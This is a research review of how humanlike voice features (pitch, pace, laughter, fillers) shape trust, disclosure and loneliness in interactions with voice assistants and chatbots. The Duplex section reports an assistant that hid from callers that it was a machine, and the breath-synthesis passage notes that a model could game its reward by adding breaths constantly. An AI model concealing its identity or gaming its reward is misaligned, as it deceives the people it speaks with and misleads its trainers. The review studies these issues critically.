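Researchers have studied pitch more than any other feature of the voice, and their findings conflict. Even studies using the same set of recordings, of Scottish people saying "hello", have had opposite results. According to the review by Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues, listeners who scored these voices on a nine-point scale found men with higher voices more trustworthy. Other researchers later made a higher and a lower version of 33 of the voices, and listeners who chose between them found the lower versions more trustworthy. Results also vary with context. Lower voices did better in two studies of political speech. In a study of male speakers, a lower voice helped when the man's words were friendly and a higher one when they were hostile.

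For machine voices, six of the ten studies in the review link higher pitch to more trust, but three of those six did not test the machine's pitch on its own. One measured the pitch of the user's voice, and two changed several things at once. A fire-warden simulation, for example, compared a fast, high, varied "urgent" voice with a slow, flat "calm" one. Two studies changed only the average pitch of a synthetic voice, and neither found a significant effect on trust.

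*The role of valence, dominance, and pitch in perceptions of artificial intelligence* (Shiramizu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) was a better test because it used 46 synthetic voices. The researchers made a higher and a lower version of each voice, averaging about 185 and 142 hertz, and every version read the same sentence about rainbows. Forty people rated how trustworthy the recordings sounded. Raising the pitch added 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, which was not statistically significant. A different group heard the lower versions as more dominant.

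Another of their experiments raises doubts about what such ratings mean. Listeners heard each of the 46 voices say five unrelated words, including "father" and "boot", and rated the voices on 17 traits. Ratings of trustworthiness, competence, attractiveness and emotional stability were so closely correlated that one statistical dimension could represent them all. Such words reveal little about a speaker's honesty, so the listeners were probably reporting how much they liked the sound of the voice. Few researchers in this field guard against this problem. Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues judged that only six of the 24 studies they reviewed clearly defined trust.

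Findings on pace are more consistent. In a Japanese experiment that used video, 466 students trusted a woman more when she spoke at 510 syllables a minute than at 330. Faster machine voices also did better in customer service and investment tasks, perhaps because fast speech suggests the speaker knows the subject. But for advice on mental wellness, the trend favoured a slower, quieter and lower voice, though not significantly. People may want an adviser on stress to sound like a therapist and a billing agent to sound efficient, in which case no single way of sounding human would raise trust in every setting.

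### Putting money on a voice

The investment game comes closer to measuring reliance, because players can lose by trusting the wrong partner. Torre, Goslin and White used it in 2020 with recordings of four British women speaking in a neutral or amused tone. The 108 British players, mostly of student age, invested more with partners who had a "smiling" voice.

Knight, Lavan and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of perceived vocal traits on trusting behaviours*, tested whether the sound of a voice alone could raise trust. They recorded one man saying short phrases such as "Get ready, it's me", once cheerfully and once neutrally. Separate groups of listeners rated each version for trustworthiness, giving the cheerful voice 5.29 out of 7 and the neutral one 4.17. Then 80 new participants played 20 rounds of a game with a partner who had one of these voices. The partner was really a program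 that the researchers had set to play either generously or meanly.

Each round, a player received 10 units and had to invest at least one. The game tripled the investment, as usual. A generous partner returned 180% of the original investment on average, so a player who invested 8 would get back 14.4 and finish the round with 16.4. A mean partner returned 60% on average, so the same investment would leave the player with 6.8. The best strategy was therefore to invest everything with a generous partner and the minimum with a mean one.

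Players did learn to tell the partners apart, but the voice made almost no difference:

| Partner | Cheerful voice | Neutral voice |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 7.68 units | 7.61 units |
| Mean | 4.00 units | 4.46 units |

In the first round, before players knew how their partner would behave, they invested 6.15 units with the cheerful voice and 5.70 with the neutral one, which was not a significant difference. Over the whole game, the data favoured a model with no effect of voice by about ten to one. But each condition had only 20 players, so the cheerful voice could still have had a modest effect, perhaps as much as one unit.

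The most likely reason for the conflict with the earlier result is the wording. In the games run by Torre's group, partners talked about the money, with lines like "I will return more money from this moment, this is a promise." A smile may make a promise easier to believe but add nothing to "Get ready, it's me." If so, a warm voice would matter most in a product that already asks users, in words, to trust it. But the earlier games also used several speakers and regional accents, so stereotypes about accents may have affected the result. Knight and colleagues also point out that their two voices differed by only about one point in rated trustworthiness, a smaller gap than the one between faces that have changed investments in similar games.

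Researchers also disagree about what happens when a pleasant-sounding partner behaves badly. Knight and colleagues describe a "beauty penalty" in some of the earlier work, where players invested especially little with a partner who sounded trustworthy but turned out to be mean. In the smiling-voice study that Haresamudram and colleagues cite, however, players kept trusting the voice. *The Human Takes It All* summarises a version with a robot, in which players trusted a synthetic voice more when the robot was generous and a human voice more when it was mean. Players therefore distinguished better between good and bad behaviour when the robot sounded like a machine. That would be worrying for calibrated trust if it held up, but the experiment on the cheerful voice found no sign that the voice either protected a mean partner from losing trust or made the loss worse.

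### Eerie voices

A more humanlike voice could also lower trust. The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like a robot more as it becomes more humanlike, until it is almost human but slightly wrong and they suddenly find it eerie. They warm to it again only when the imitation is nearly perfect. Researchers call this dip the uncanny valley. *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?* (2025) cites work that extends the idea to speech, where nearly human prosody with small irregularities can cause discomfort or distrust.

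Experiments with recorded voices have not found the dip. In *The Human Takes It All*, 95 adults heard the same sentences spoken by a woman, by IBM's Watson voice and by the voice of Sophia, a humanoid robot. They rated the woman 5.82 out of 7 for trustworthiness and each synthetic voice about 3.3. For eeriness, they rated the woman 1.89 and the synthetic voices about 3.8. Native English speakers rated the synthetic voices more harshly than other listeners did, perhaps because they noticed more of the faults.

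In *Robot Voices in Daily Life*, Schreibelmayr and Mara (2022) told 163 people that they would hear a service robot, then played each of them one of five voices reading the same German text. One voice was a real woman's, and it received the highest ratings for pleasantness and the lowest for eeriness. A synthetic voice with a metallic echo was rated the eeriest.

Schreibelmayr and Mara measured acceptance, not trust. The more human a voice seemed, the more willing people were to accept the robot in every role they considered. Acceptance also varied widely by role, averaging 4.07 out of 5 for information and navigation, 1.98 for care and 1.68 for companionship.

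Neither experiment included a voice from the range where Mori's dip should occur. On Schreibelmayr and Mara's five-point scale of human-likeness, the best synthetic voice scored 2.19 and the woman's voice 3.85. In *The Human Takes It All*, the corresponding scores were about 3 and 6.5 on a seven-point scale. Both experiments show that people prefer a human voice to an obviously synthetic one, but they provide little evidence about voices that are almost human. There is also little direct evidence that an eerie voice reduces trust. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a systematic review of the subject, includes an experiment on robot voices with only eight participants.

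Synthetic speech may no longer fall into the uncanny valley, at least in short clips. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested listeners on recordings based on telephone scams. Most listeners mistook six of the eight AI clips for human speech and five of the eight human clips for AI. They tended to suspect voices that sounded too smooth.

People can prefer to talk to a voice they find less human. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) directly compared actors with six commercial text-to-speech systems. Listeners judged the synthetic voice more human than the actor in 19% of trials, but said they would rather talk to the synthetic voice in 36%, and in 49% for the most popular system.

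Girard and colleagues also found that voices from the same system differed from each other about three-quarters as much as the systems differed from each other. This is another reason to be cautious about experiments that used one voice per condition, including the two on eeriness.

### Trust in a person and trust in a technology

People could trust a talking machine as they trust a friend to be honest or as they trust a lift to work. Haresamudram and colleagues measured both kinds of trust, using questions about competence, benevolence and integrity for trust in a person, and about functionality, helpfulness and reliability for trust in a technology. If a humanlike voice makes people treat a machine as a social actor, as Reeves and Nass argued, it might raise the first kind of trust without affecting the second.

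The experiment used videos of a travel assistant called Otto, which talked a woman through booking a holiday. Otto was either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot. It had a real man's voice, the same recording distorted to sound robotic, a modern AI voice or an older computer voice. The script was the same in every video. After excluding invalid responses, the researchers had ratings from 785 people, who each watched one video.

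The two trust scores did not differ significantly from each other in any version. In the main analysis, which left out the distorted voice, neither the voice nor the body significantly changed either score. The effect of voice on trust in the technology narrowly missed significance, with a p-value of 0.051 against the usual threshold of 0.05. Yet people rated the real voice and the AI voice as clearly more human and more likable than the older computer voice.

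The distorted voice was a mistake in the design. Thirty-two viewers complained about it as unclear, weird or unpleasant. When the analysis included it, trust in the technology varied significantly across the voices, but trust in the person still did not. Haresamudram and colleagues think a bad voice may make people doubt that a machine works. This is plausible, though no pair of voices differed significantly in follow-up tests.

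The videos also left little room for a humanlike voice to raise trust. Otto always completed the booking, and the typical trust score was already 6 out of 7 in most versions. The viewers had nothing at stake and were watching someone else's conversation.

Live contact can give a different result. In *How Embodiment Shapes Trust and Engagement*, Biswas and Murray had 71 people play rock-paper-scissors against Amazon's Alexa and against Pepper, a humanoid robot. Pepper scored higher on trust, 4.18 to 3.87. But Pepper has a face and arms as well as a different voice, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the voice. It is also unclear what trusting an opponent at rock-paper-scissors involves.

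### Enjoyment and perceived risk

Andrew Chen and his colleagues at the University of Kansas surveyed 277 people who use voice assistants like Siri and Alexa at home. People who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less of a security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Enjoyment accounted for most of the link between human-likeness and perceived risk. Chen says in KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* that people tend to trust a friendlier voice "and forget about the security risk."

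The survey can't establish that causal claim, because Chen's team looked for patterns in how users described assistants they already owned and did not vary the voice. People who like their Alexa may call it humanlike and worry less about it because they like it. The measure of human-likeness was also broad, covering appearance and personality along with voice. Users who see little risk may be right, so a low risk score isn't a sign of misplaced trust unless researchers also know how secure the product is.

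Klein and Utz (2026), in *Tool or Social Actor?*, surveyed active users of conversational AI in four waves, with 618 people in the first and 485 in the last, and asked how credible they found the system. Some used it mainly by voice and others mainly by text. In a given wave, people who saw the AI as more of a social actor than a tool tended to enjoy it more and think it more intelligent, and these opinions were in turn linked to finding it more credible. Using voice instead of text had no such indirect effect on credibility.

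Klein and Utz then looked at changes within each person. The data did not support the expected sequence, in which a person begins to see the AI as a social actor, comes to enjoy it more, and later finds it more credible. This is a reason to be careful with the Kansas result, which depends on a similar chain through enjoyment, though its outcome was perceived risk rather than credibility. Klein and Utz's participants had chosen whether to talk or type, and the survey compared voice with text, not expressive voices with flat ones.

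### Countries and wording

An average effect may also hide opposite effects in different countries. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested more and less humanlike versions of a chatbot in several countries. The more humanlike version increased anthropomorphism in all of them, but some design choices that raised trust or engagement in one country could lower it in another.

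The experiments used a text chatbot, so they can't show how people in those countries would respond to a warm voice. But they do show that people can see a machine as more human without trusting it more, as viewers of the Otto videos also did. Both sides of the dispute assume that the two go together. The voice research is poorly suited to detecting differences between groups of people, because most of its listeners have been students and all but a few of its studies come from Europe and North America.

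Trust also depends on what a voice expresses. In *Empathic, humorous, and... trustworthy?*, Jonas and Taddicken had German listeners judge a voice-based AI moment by moment while it explained science. Their ratings of its trustworthiness dropped briefly when it was humorous, apparently because they expected such information to be neutral and objective. They rated empathic expressions as more trustworthy, though this effect was less noticeable. A joke depends on its words, so these changes may have had little to do with the tone of voice. Still, the results suggest that making an assistant more expressive can reduce trust in it.

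### Voice and track record

The sharpest conflict in this evidence is between *The Human Takes It All*, where the human voice scored about two and a half points higher on trustworthiness, and the Otto experiment, where a human voice made no significant difference. Hearing several voices probably explains part of the conflict. Listeners in the first study heard a woman and two machines in random order, which drew attention to the contrast, while each Otto viewer heard only one version of the assistant. But this can't explain all of it, because Knight and colleagues' listeners also heard only one voice each, and those who heard the cheerful one still rated it more than a point higher.

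The other difference is that Otto's viewers saw it do its job. Players in the investment game also saw what their partner returned, and the partner's behaviour accounted for about half of the variation in what they invested. Both groups had better evidence than the voice. A voice may therefore have the most influence at the start, or when users can't tell whether an answer was right, as with the caller who asks the pharmacy line about ibuprofen. The first round of the investment game should have shown this early effect, but its result was inconclusive.

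Trust could also grow over time if people become attached to a voice they hear every day. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of research on these systems, warns that ratings of how appropriate an agent seems in a short session don't predict long-term relationships with it, and calls for measuring trust over time separately.

A human-sounding voice often improves first impressions, especially compared with an obviously artificial one. The evidence that it makes people rely on a machine more is much weaker and comes largely from games in which the partner also made promises. A direct test would have a current speech-to-speech model give both good and bad advice, keep the wording the same across more and less humanlike voices, and count how often people followed the advice. The closest test so far is the periscope experiment by Carter and colleagues, in which a more humanlike voice alone did not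 help students judge the advice.

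## What laughter, breaths and hesitations do

Pitch and pace affect a whole conversation, but a laugh or an "um" happens at one moment, and its effect depends heavily on timing. A field experiment with 11,000 truck drivers examined these sounds and recorded what people did on real phone calls instead of how they rated a voice.

### Why people laugh together

People laugh for many reasons besides amusement. Krepsz, Horváth and colleagues (2023), in *‘Should we laugh?’*, list bonding, affection, agreement and empathy among the things a laugh can signal. A laugh can also ease tension, as when a job candidate knocks over a glass of water and chuckles.

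People often laugh in reply to someone else's laughter. *Individual Differences in Laughter Perception Reveal Roles for Mentalizing and Sensorimotor Systems* reports that chimpanzees do this too, and that their play lasts longer when one animal echoes another's laugh. When two people talk, the speaker is more likely than the listener to laugh first, according to *Social Context Disambiguates the Interpretation of Laughter*, so the listener usually has to choose whether to join in.

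The type of laugh matters too. *Towards a social functional account of laughter* distinguishes laughs that reward the other person, laughs that smooth the conversation and laughs that assert dominance. People also laugh to taunt or exclude others. Listeners can't always tell from the sound alone whether a laugh is sincere. *Laughter and culture* describes an experiment in which 884 listeners around the world judged whether laughs were real or fake. They were right 56–69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A deliberate laugh may still be welcome, because it often expresses polite agreement.

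### A robot that laughs back

Inoue, Lala and Kawahara (2022), in *Can a robot laugh with you?*, built a system that lets Erica, a humanlike robot at Kyoto University, join in when a user laughs. They began with 82 speed-dating conversations between male students and Erica, with an actress in another room speaking for the robot. After they removed very short laughs and laughs that were themselves replies, 1,657 laughs remained that the actresses could have answered. The actresses laughed back within two seconds at 268 of them, or 16%.

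The system works in three steps:

1. A neural network checks whether the user's utterance ends in a laugh. In tests it caught 88% of the laughs, and 78% of those it reported were real.
2. A simpler statistical model predicts whether to join in, from the sound of the laugh alone. It chose 53% of the laughs that the actresses had answered, but only 21% of all the laughs it chose were ones they had answered. Random choice would have scored 16% on both measures.
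3. A similar model picks either a quiet "social" laugh, which fills out the conversation, or a "mirthful" one, which sounds amused. It did clearly better than chance, although people find this distinction hard as well. Five annotators agreed unanimously on only 116 of the 268 laughs.

The second step is the weak one. The researchers tried adding the user's words to the model, but this didn't improve it.

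To test the whole system, two men, one of them Inoue, recorded four short conversations with Erica. The researchers edited each recording into three versions, in which Erica laughed selectively, never laughed, or answered every laugh with a social laugh. At least 30 people rated each conversation on seven-point scales. The selective version averaged 4.61 for empathy, compared with 4.53 for always laughing and 4.30 for never laughing.

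The scores varied more between conversations than these averages show. In the first conversation, always laughing was the worst policy, scoring 4.00 for empathy against 4.54 for the selective version and 4.39 for never laughing. In the third it was the best, at 4.93 against 4.30 for the selective version. Inoue and colleagues think the prediction step failed there. But the selective version also used only mirthful laughs in that conversation, so listeners may have preferred the quieter kind. The system did best in the longest conversation, where the user laughed 12 times and Erica joined in seven times, using both types of laugh.

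Four conversations are too few to show when a machine should laugh. The raters also listened to other people's conversations, and the researchers never asked them whether they would trust Erica or take its advice.

### Laughs and breaths in newer models

A speech-to-speech model doesn't need three separate steps, but it still has to respond at the right moment. *VideoFDB* (Mazumdar, Park and colleagues, 2026) played clips from real video calls to several models and had a language model score the replies from 0 to 5. The clips tested nonverbal cues such as pauses, facial expressions and laughter. The people in the original calls scored 4.20 overall, while the best of four commercial models scored 3.17.

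Some models were also slow. With audio as the only input, median delays ranged from 1.2 seconds for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live to 5 seconds for OpenAI's gpt-realtime-mini. A laugh that arrives five seconds late will probably sound like a reaction to something else. These figures cover all the cues together, not just laughter, and the models are older than GPT-Live. The scoring model also used transcripts and written descriptions instead of audio, so its scores don't reflect whether a laugh sounded kind.

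Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Speech LLMs That Breathe*, trained two speech models to produce 13 kinds of nonverbal sound, including laughs, sighs and breaths. A separate program, trained on real Mandarin speech to predict where such sounds occur, rewarded the models for suitable choices. It halved the reward for breaths because they fit almost anywhere, and a model could otherwise have earned easy rewards by adding them constantly.

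After the models were trained, the program classified 92–98% of the sounds as appropriate. This high score is less impressive because the models had been trained against the same program. Five human raters rated the quality of the sounds between 3.78 and 4.08 out of 5. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether a well-placed breath makes anyone trust or believe the speaker.

Models also have trouble recognising these sounds from users. In *The NVVSpeech Challenge 2026*, Xue, Cao and colleagues (2026) report that breaths and gasps are persistently difficult to recognise. A system may therefore miss a caller's gasp at a price or a diagnosis.

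### When laughing back goes wrong

Users often laugh at a machine because it has made a mistake. *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots*, a workshop report, gives an invented example in which a customer orders a vegan bean burger, the system asks whether a "vegan beef burger" is correct, and the customer bursts out laughing, which means no. A system like Erica's, which uses the sound of the laugh to decide whether to join in, might laugh along and leave the order wrong.

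A laugh can also be too cheerful. Inoue and colleagues point out that someone describing a misfortune may appreciate a sympathetic chuckle but feel embarrassed by a hearty laugh. The risk is greater when people want advice. If a caller to the pharmacy line laughs nervously and admits to taking a double dose, a friendly laugh in reply could suggest there is nothing to worry about.

### "Um" and the Duplex dispute

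Hesitations caused a public argument before laughter did. In May 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, an assistant that phones businesses to make appointments. *Google Duplex* (Leviathan, 2018) presented it as a remedy for the frustration of talking to "stilted computerized voices". The assistant said "um" and "er", and in the demonstration calls it didn't tell the people who answered that it was a machine.

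Critics called Duplex's hesitations "deception by design", according to Speech Technology's *Google's Duplex Lets a Bot Be Your Voice*. The entrepreneur Anil Dash, quoted by South Carolina Public Radio (2018), argued that people must give informed consent to any interaction with technology and that Duplex had an "unfixable flaw". In its first blog post, Google promised only to experiment with the right approach to transparency, but it soon promised "disclosure built-in". Meyer (2018), in *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off*, thought the company had been late to recognise this concern. Scientific American later reported that Duplex now opened its calls with "Hi, I'm the Google Assistant" but had kept the "umms" and "ahs".

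Disclosure largely resolves Dash's objection, since people who know they are talking to a machine can hang up. But an "um" can still mislead them. The experiment by Bellinghausen and colleagues showed that listeners hear an "uh" as doubt even from a machine, though a designer may have added it only to make the voice sound natural.

A machine can sound unsure without seeming less capable. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025) had people in Ireland play a game in which they and a simulated agent took turns naming pictures. The agent used recorded synthetic speech and either spoke fluently or began its descriptions with "uh" or "um". Among the 56 people in the analysis, ratings of competence and dependability fell over the course of the game for the fluent agent but not for the hesitant one. Ratings of how human the two seemed did not differ significantly. People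 may hear a single "um" as doubt about an answer but repeated hesitation as a sign of care, though the experiment didn't test this.

Taking part in a conversation also seems to change how people hear hesitations. Cohn, Chen and Yu (2019) added fillers such as "um", interjections such as "Wow!", or both to an Alexa chatbot, and more than 5,000 people talked to it at home. Fillers and interjections each raised users' ratings of how likely they were to talk to the bot again, and the combination raised them most. When other people only listened to conversations, interjections still helped but fillers didn't. This is another reason for caution about the Erica results, which came entirely from listeners.

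### The truck-driver experiment

In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) tested a chatbot that says "um" but discloses that it is a machine, much the same combination Google had settled on. YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads, used a chatbot to phone 11,000 drivers. The chatbot described a load, asked whether the driver could take it and checked that the truck was empty. The sample calls in the paper's appendix all lasted less than a minute.

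The researchers randomly assigned each driver to one of six versions. The plain chatbot introduced itself only as "the dispatcher". Another version first announced that it was an AI customer service agent. The other four added interjections ("eh", "mm-hmm", "super!"), fillers ("so, um", "that, uh"), both, or both plus the announcement. With the plain version, roughly 85% of drivers responded and 35% showed some interest in taking an order. The table gives the changes from those figures in percentage points.

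| Version | Response | Interest in an order |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Interjections | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| Fillers | +7.3 | +19.7 |
| Interjections and fillers | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Interjections, fillers and disclosure | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

Disclosure reduced the number of drivers who responded but did not detectably reduce interest in the platform's orders. Drivers who responded after the disclosure were more likely to show interest than those who responded to the plain chatbot, so many of those who hung up would probably have declined anyway.

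The disclosed chatbot with both additions got about as many responses as the plain, undisclosed one, so by that comparison the humanlike words made up for disclosure. But Xu and colleagues also compared the disclosed chatbot with an undisclosed one that used the same additions, and disclosure still lowered response by 5.5 points. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, an article from Xu's university, reports that the additions had a similar benefit with and without disclosure. That is true of interest in orders but not of response.

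The two disclosed versions give the best evidence of how drivers respond when they know they are talking to a machine. In these versions, adding the humanlike words raised response by about 13 points and interest by about 14. In the undisclosed versions, some of the gain may have come from drivers who thought they were talking to a person. The disclosed chatbot also went on to say "I am the dispatcher", so a driver who missed the first sentence could have made the same mistake.

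The results are weaker evidence about the sound of the voice than they appear, because the additions were words in a script. "Super!" expresses enthusiasm in print too, and no version included laughter. Fillers alone also scored higher on interest than the combination, so adding more humanlike features didn't always help.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the additions worked by raising trust. They didn't measure trust directly, but fillers increased the share of drivers who gave the chatbot information by 10.6 percentage points. However, a driver who wants the load has a practical reason to say where the truck is, so the extra information could reflect interest rather than trust. Interjections alone raised interest without significantly increasing the share who gave information, which doesn't fit the trust explanation well.

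Showing interest in paid work is closer to persuasion than a rating of empathy is, but it's still far from changing someone's mind, and it isn't the same as accepting an order. When the researchers split interest into high, middling and low, the largest gains were in middling interest, and only fillers used alone significantly increased high interest.

Some evidence suggests that the effect lasted. After YunYou adopted the humanlike features, response rose by 6.8 points and interest by 12.4 among 572 drivers the chatbot phoned both before and after the change. But this comparison had no control group, so changes in the freight market or the loads on offer could explain part of the rise.

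## Whether people disclose more to an expressive voice, and what weeks of use change

In the truck-driver experiment, more drivers gave information to a chatbot that said "um", but it was mostly the kind a dispatcher needs, like where the truck was. Self-disclosure usually means revealing something harder to say, such as how much someone drinks. A warm voice might help, because people confide in someone who sounds sympathetic. But people also hide things from anyone who might think less of them, so a more human-sounding machine could make them feel more judged. Speaking also has drawbacks, since someone in the next room may overhear and a speaker can't delete a sentence before sending it.

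### Believing that nobody is listening

*It's Only a Computer* (Lucas et al., 2014) provides the best-known evidence on feeling judged. In the study, 239 people answered questions about their health and mood from Ellie, an animated on-screen interviewer who spoke aloud. The researchers told some participants that Ellie was automated and others that a person controlled her. Those who believed she was automated reported less fear of disclosing and made less effort to look good. They also showed their sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

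The experiment varied what people believed about Ellie, not how she sounded. It suggests that people hold back when they think a human is listening. A humanlike voice would have the same effect only if it made people feel that a human was listening even when they knew otherwise, which is roughly what Reeves and Nass would predict. But Ellie had a face and a voice, and people who thought she was automated still opened up to her. People may talk most freely to something that seems kind and that they firmly believe is a machine.

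People who confide in a voice assistant because "it's only a computer" may be wrong about who will eventually hear what they say, since OpenAI lists material from users among the training data for GPT-Live.

### Longer answers and more intimate ones

People say more when they talk than when they type. *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews* (Valli, 2026) compared 252 AI-led interviews in which one group answered by voice, another typed, and a third could do either. Spoken answers had 236% more words and 28% more themes than typed ones, and the third group fell in between.

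People spoke 336 words for every 100 they typed. The number of themes rose much less, so speech contained only about 40% as many themes per word as typing. This is typical of ordinary speech. Someone might type "Money's tight since I lost my job" but say "Well, I suppose it's money, really, it's been a bit, you know, tight, ever since the job went," which reveals the same thing in more than twice as many words.

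The people who talked raised more themes, but the extra themes weren't necessarily intimate, since a complaint about a product's packaging counts as one. Participants rated their own willingness to open up about the same in all three groups, and most of them (55%) would rather have typed, for comfort and privacy.

The study compared ways of answering and did not test a warmer interviewer against a colder one. Valli also has a commercial interest in the method. The programme for a talk titled *Static Online Surveys vs AI-Moderated Interviews* lists her as head of research at Glaut, whose interview platform the study used. But independent survey research has had similar results. *Information content in text and voice response formats for open-ended survey questions*, an experiment with a US sample, found that spoken answers tended to be longer but only slightly more informative. It measured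 information by entropy, which is higher when the words in an answer are harder to predict.

### Four weeks of ChatGPT by text and by voice

Interviews last only minutes, but the worry about expressive voices is mostly about people who use them every day. After its 2024 warning about emotional reliance, OpenAI ran a trial of daily use with the MIT Media Lab. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported on 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at OpenAI.

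Fang and colleagues randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also assigned each person to discuss a personal topic each day, a non-personal topic each day, or whatever they liked. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a later paper from the same trial, reports that participants had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and got daily reminders. The researchers used questionnaires to measure loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the AI, and problematic use, meaning use that a person struggles to control or that gets in the way of daily life.

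Both voices were live speech. The engaging voice probably differed from the neutral one in wording as well as prosody, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT the most, at 6.16 minutes a day, against 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. The average text user didn't reach the required five minutes. The same conversation takes longer aloud, so the extra time doesn't show that voice is more absorbing. In the weather-forecast experiment by Stokes and colleagues, people took about 40% longer with speech than with text, which is almost exactly the gap here between the engaging voice and text. The difference between the two voices, 36 seconds a day, is more informative because both groups were talking.

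Text users disclosed more than voice users, and people disclosed more to the engaging voice than to the neutral one. This partly supports both predictions. Speaking aloud seems to have made people more guarded than typing did, and a warmer manner partly offset this. These findings don't conflict with Valli's results, because a person can say three times as much while confiding less.

OpenAI's summary of the trial says that text users showed more emotional cues "when averaging across messages". This average can make speech look less emotional than it is, because people who are talking take many short turns, like "yeah" and "go on", and each one counts as a message. A participant who described her divorce in one long turn and then said "right" nine times would get a low average. If the disclosure scores have the same problem, the gap between text and voice is partly an artefact. The comparison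 between the two voices is safer here too, since both kinds of conversation would contain those short turns.

### Why the benefits of voice disappeared

The trial became well known for its results on loneliness and dependence, which later changed. In the March 2025 version, Fang and colleagues reported that voice at first seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but that this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. In its summary, OpenAI said more simply that voice was associated with better well-being in brief use and worse outcomes in prolonged daily use. It added that the engaging voice had not led to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text.

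The abstract of the revised version reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. However, people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever mode they were in.

The result in the March abstract depended on how long people had used the chatbot, while the result in the revised abstract is the effect of being assigned to a mode. Only the second comparison fully benefits from randomisation. The researchers assigned people to text or voice at random, so the groups should have been alike at the start. But they didn't assign how long people used the chatbot, so the groups may no longer be alike once an analysis compares people with similar usage times.

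If lonelier people tend to use the chatbot more, comparing people with equal usage could make voice seem to protect against loneliness even if it had no effect. Six minutes a day was ordinary in the engaging-voice group, so people who averaged that much would be about as lonely as the rest of their group. In the text group it was well above average, so people with the same usage would be lonelier than most of their group. The voice users would therefore seem less lonely than the text users. This may not be the whole reason the benefit vanished, but the bias runs in the same direction as the advantage that the March version reported.

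Chance could also have contributed. Comparing two voices with text on four outcomes, and testing whether each difference changes with use, gives 16 results, not counting any for conversation topics. Even if voice had no effect, about one test in twenty would be statistically significant.

The revised result makes a large effect unlikely when people use voice for five or six minutes a day over one month. Each mode had about 327 people, enough for a good chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, or a smaller one after adjusting for people's starting scores. Voice could still have smaller effects, or effects that take longer to appear or occur only in a vulnerable minority.

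*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), published more than a year after the first version, still repeats the older finding, citing the trial as showing that the mode of interaction influenced emotional dependence and problematic use.

### Heavy use and worse outcomes

The finding from the trial that held up is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and more prone to problematic use, and spent less time with other people. ChatGPT may have caused this, but the link doesn't prove it. Lonely people may have turned to the chatbot more, or something else, like losing a job, may have left them with both more free time and less company.

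Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's starting score, which should remove most of the difference if the heavy users were merely lonelier on day one. The adjustment can't account for what happened afterwards. A man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week will probably be lonelier by the fourth, and he may spend his evenings talking to ChatGPT. In the data, he would look like someone whom the chatbot had made lonely.

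To settle the matter, researchers would have to randomly assign how long people talk, for instance by asking some to talk for five minutes a day and others for forty. Participants in this trial averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28, so the results provide little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours.

Participants were on average slightly less lonely after the four weeks, and they socialised less. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because everyone in the trial used it. A group without a chatbot might have changed in the same way, for example because of the season or the daily questions about their lives.

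People who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, tended to become more dependent on it. This too is a correlation, but it fits OpenAI's worry that misplaced trust and attachment go together. It also suggests that the user's disposition may matter more than the choice of voice.

### Loneliness over months

Longer studies of companion chatbots have found a similar link, but they also leave it unclear which causes which. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. The study suggests that causation may run both ways, with lonely people seeking out chatbots for company and then possibly becoming lonelier from using them. If so, the trial's heavy users could have been lonelier to begin with and also made lonelier by the extra use.

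*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use predicted lower well-being, apparently because heavy users had less contact with people. Following the same users makes the order of events clearer than a single survey would. But neither study tested a voice, and in this one nearly two-thirds of the users didn't return for the second survey. Those who had lost interest in the service, or were doing badly, may have been less likely to answer.

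Randomised studies of AI companions have mostly found little lasting benefit or harm. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships after 21 days. However, people who anthropomorphised the chatbot more reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. An expressive voice might strengthen this impact by increasing anthropomorphism, but the study doesn't show that because it didn't experimentally vary how human the chatbot seemed.

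UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports an experiment in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen peer, texting a supportive chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a peer became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, points out that the paired students in what appears to be the same experiment had first met briefly in person, which may have given them an advantage.

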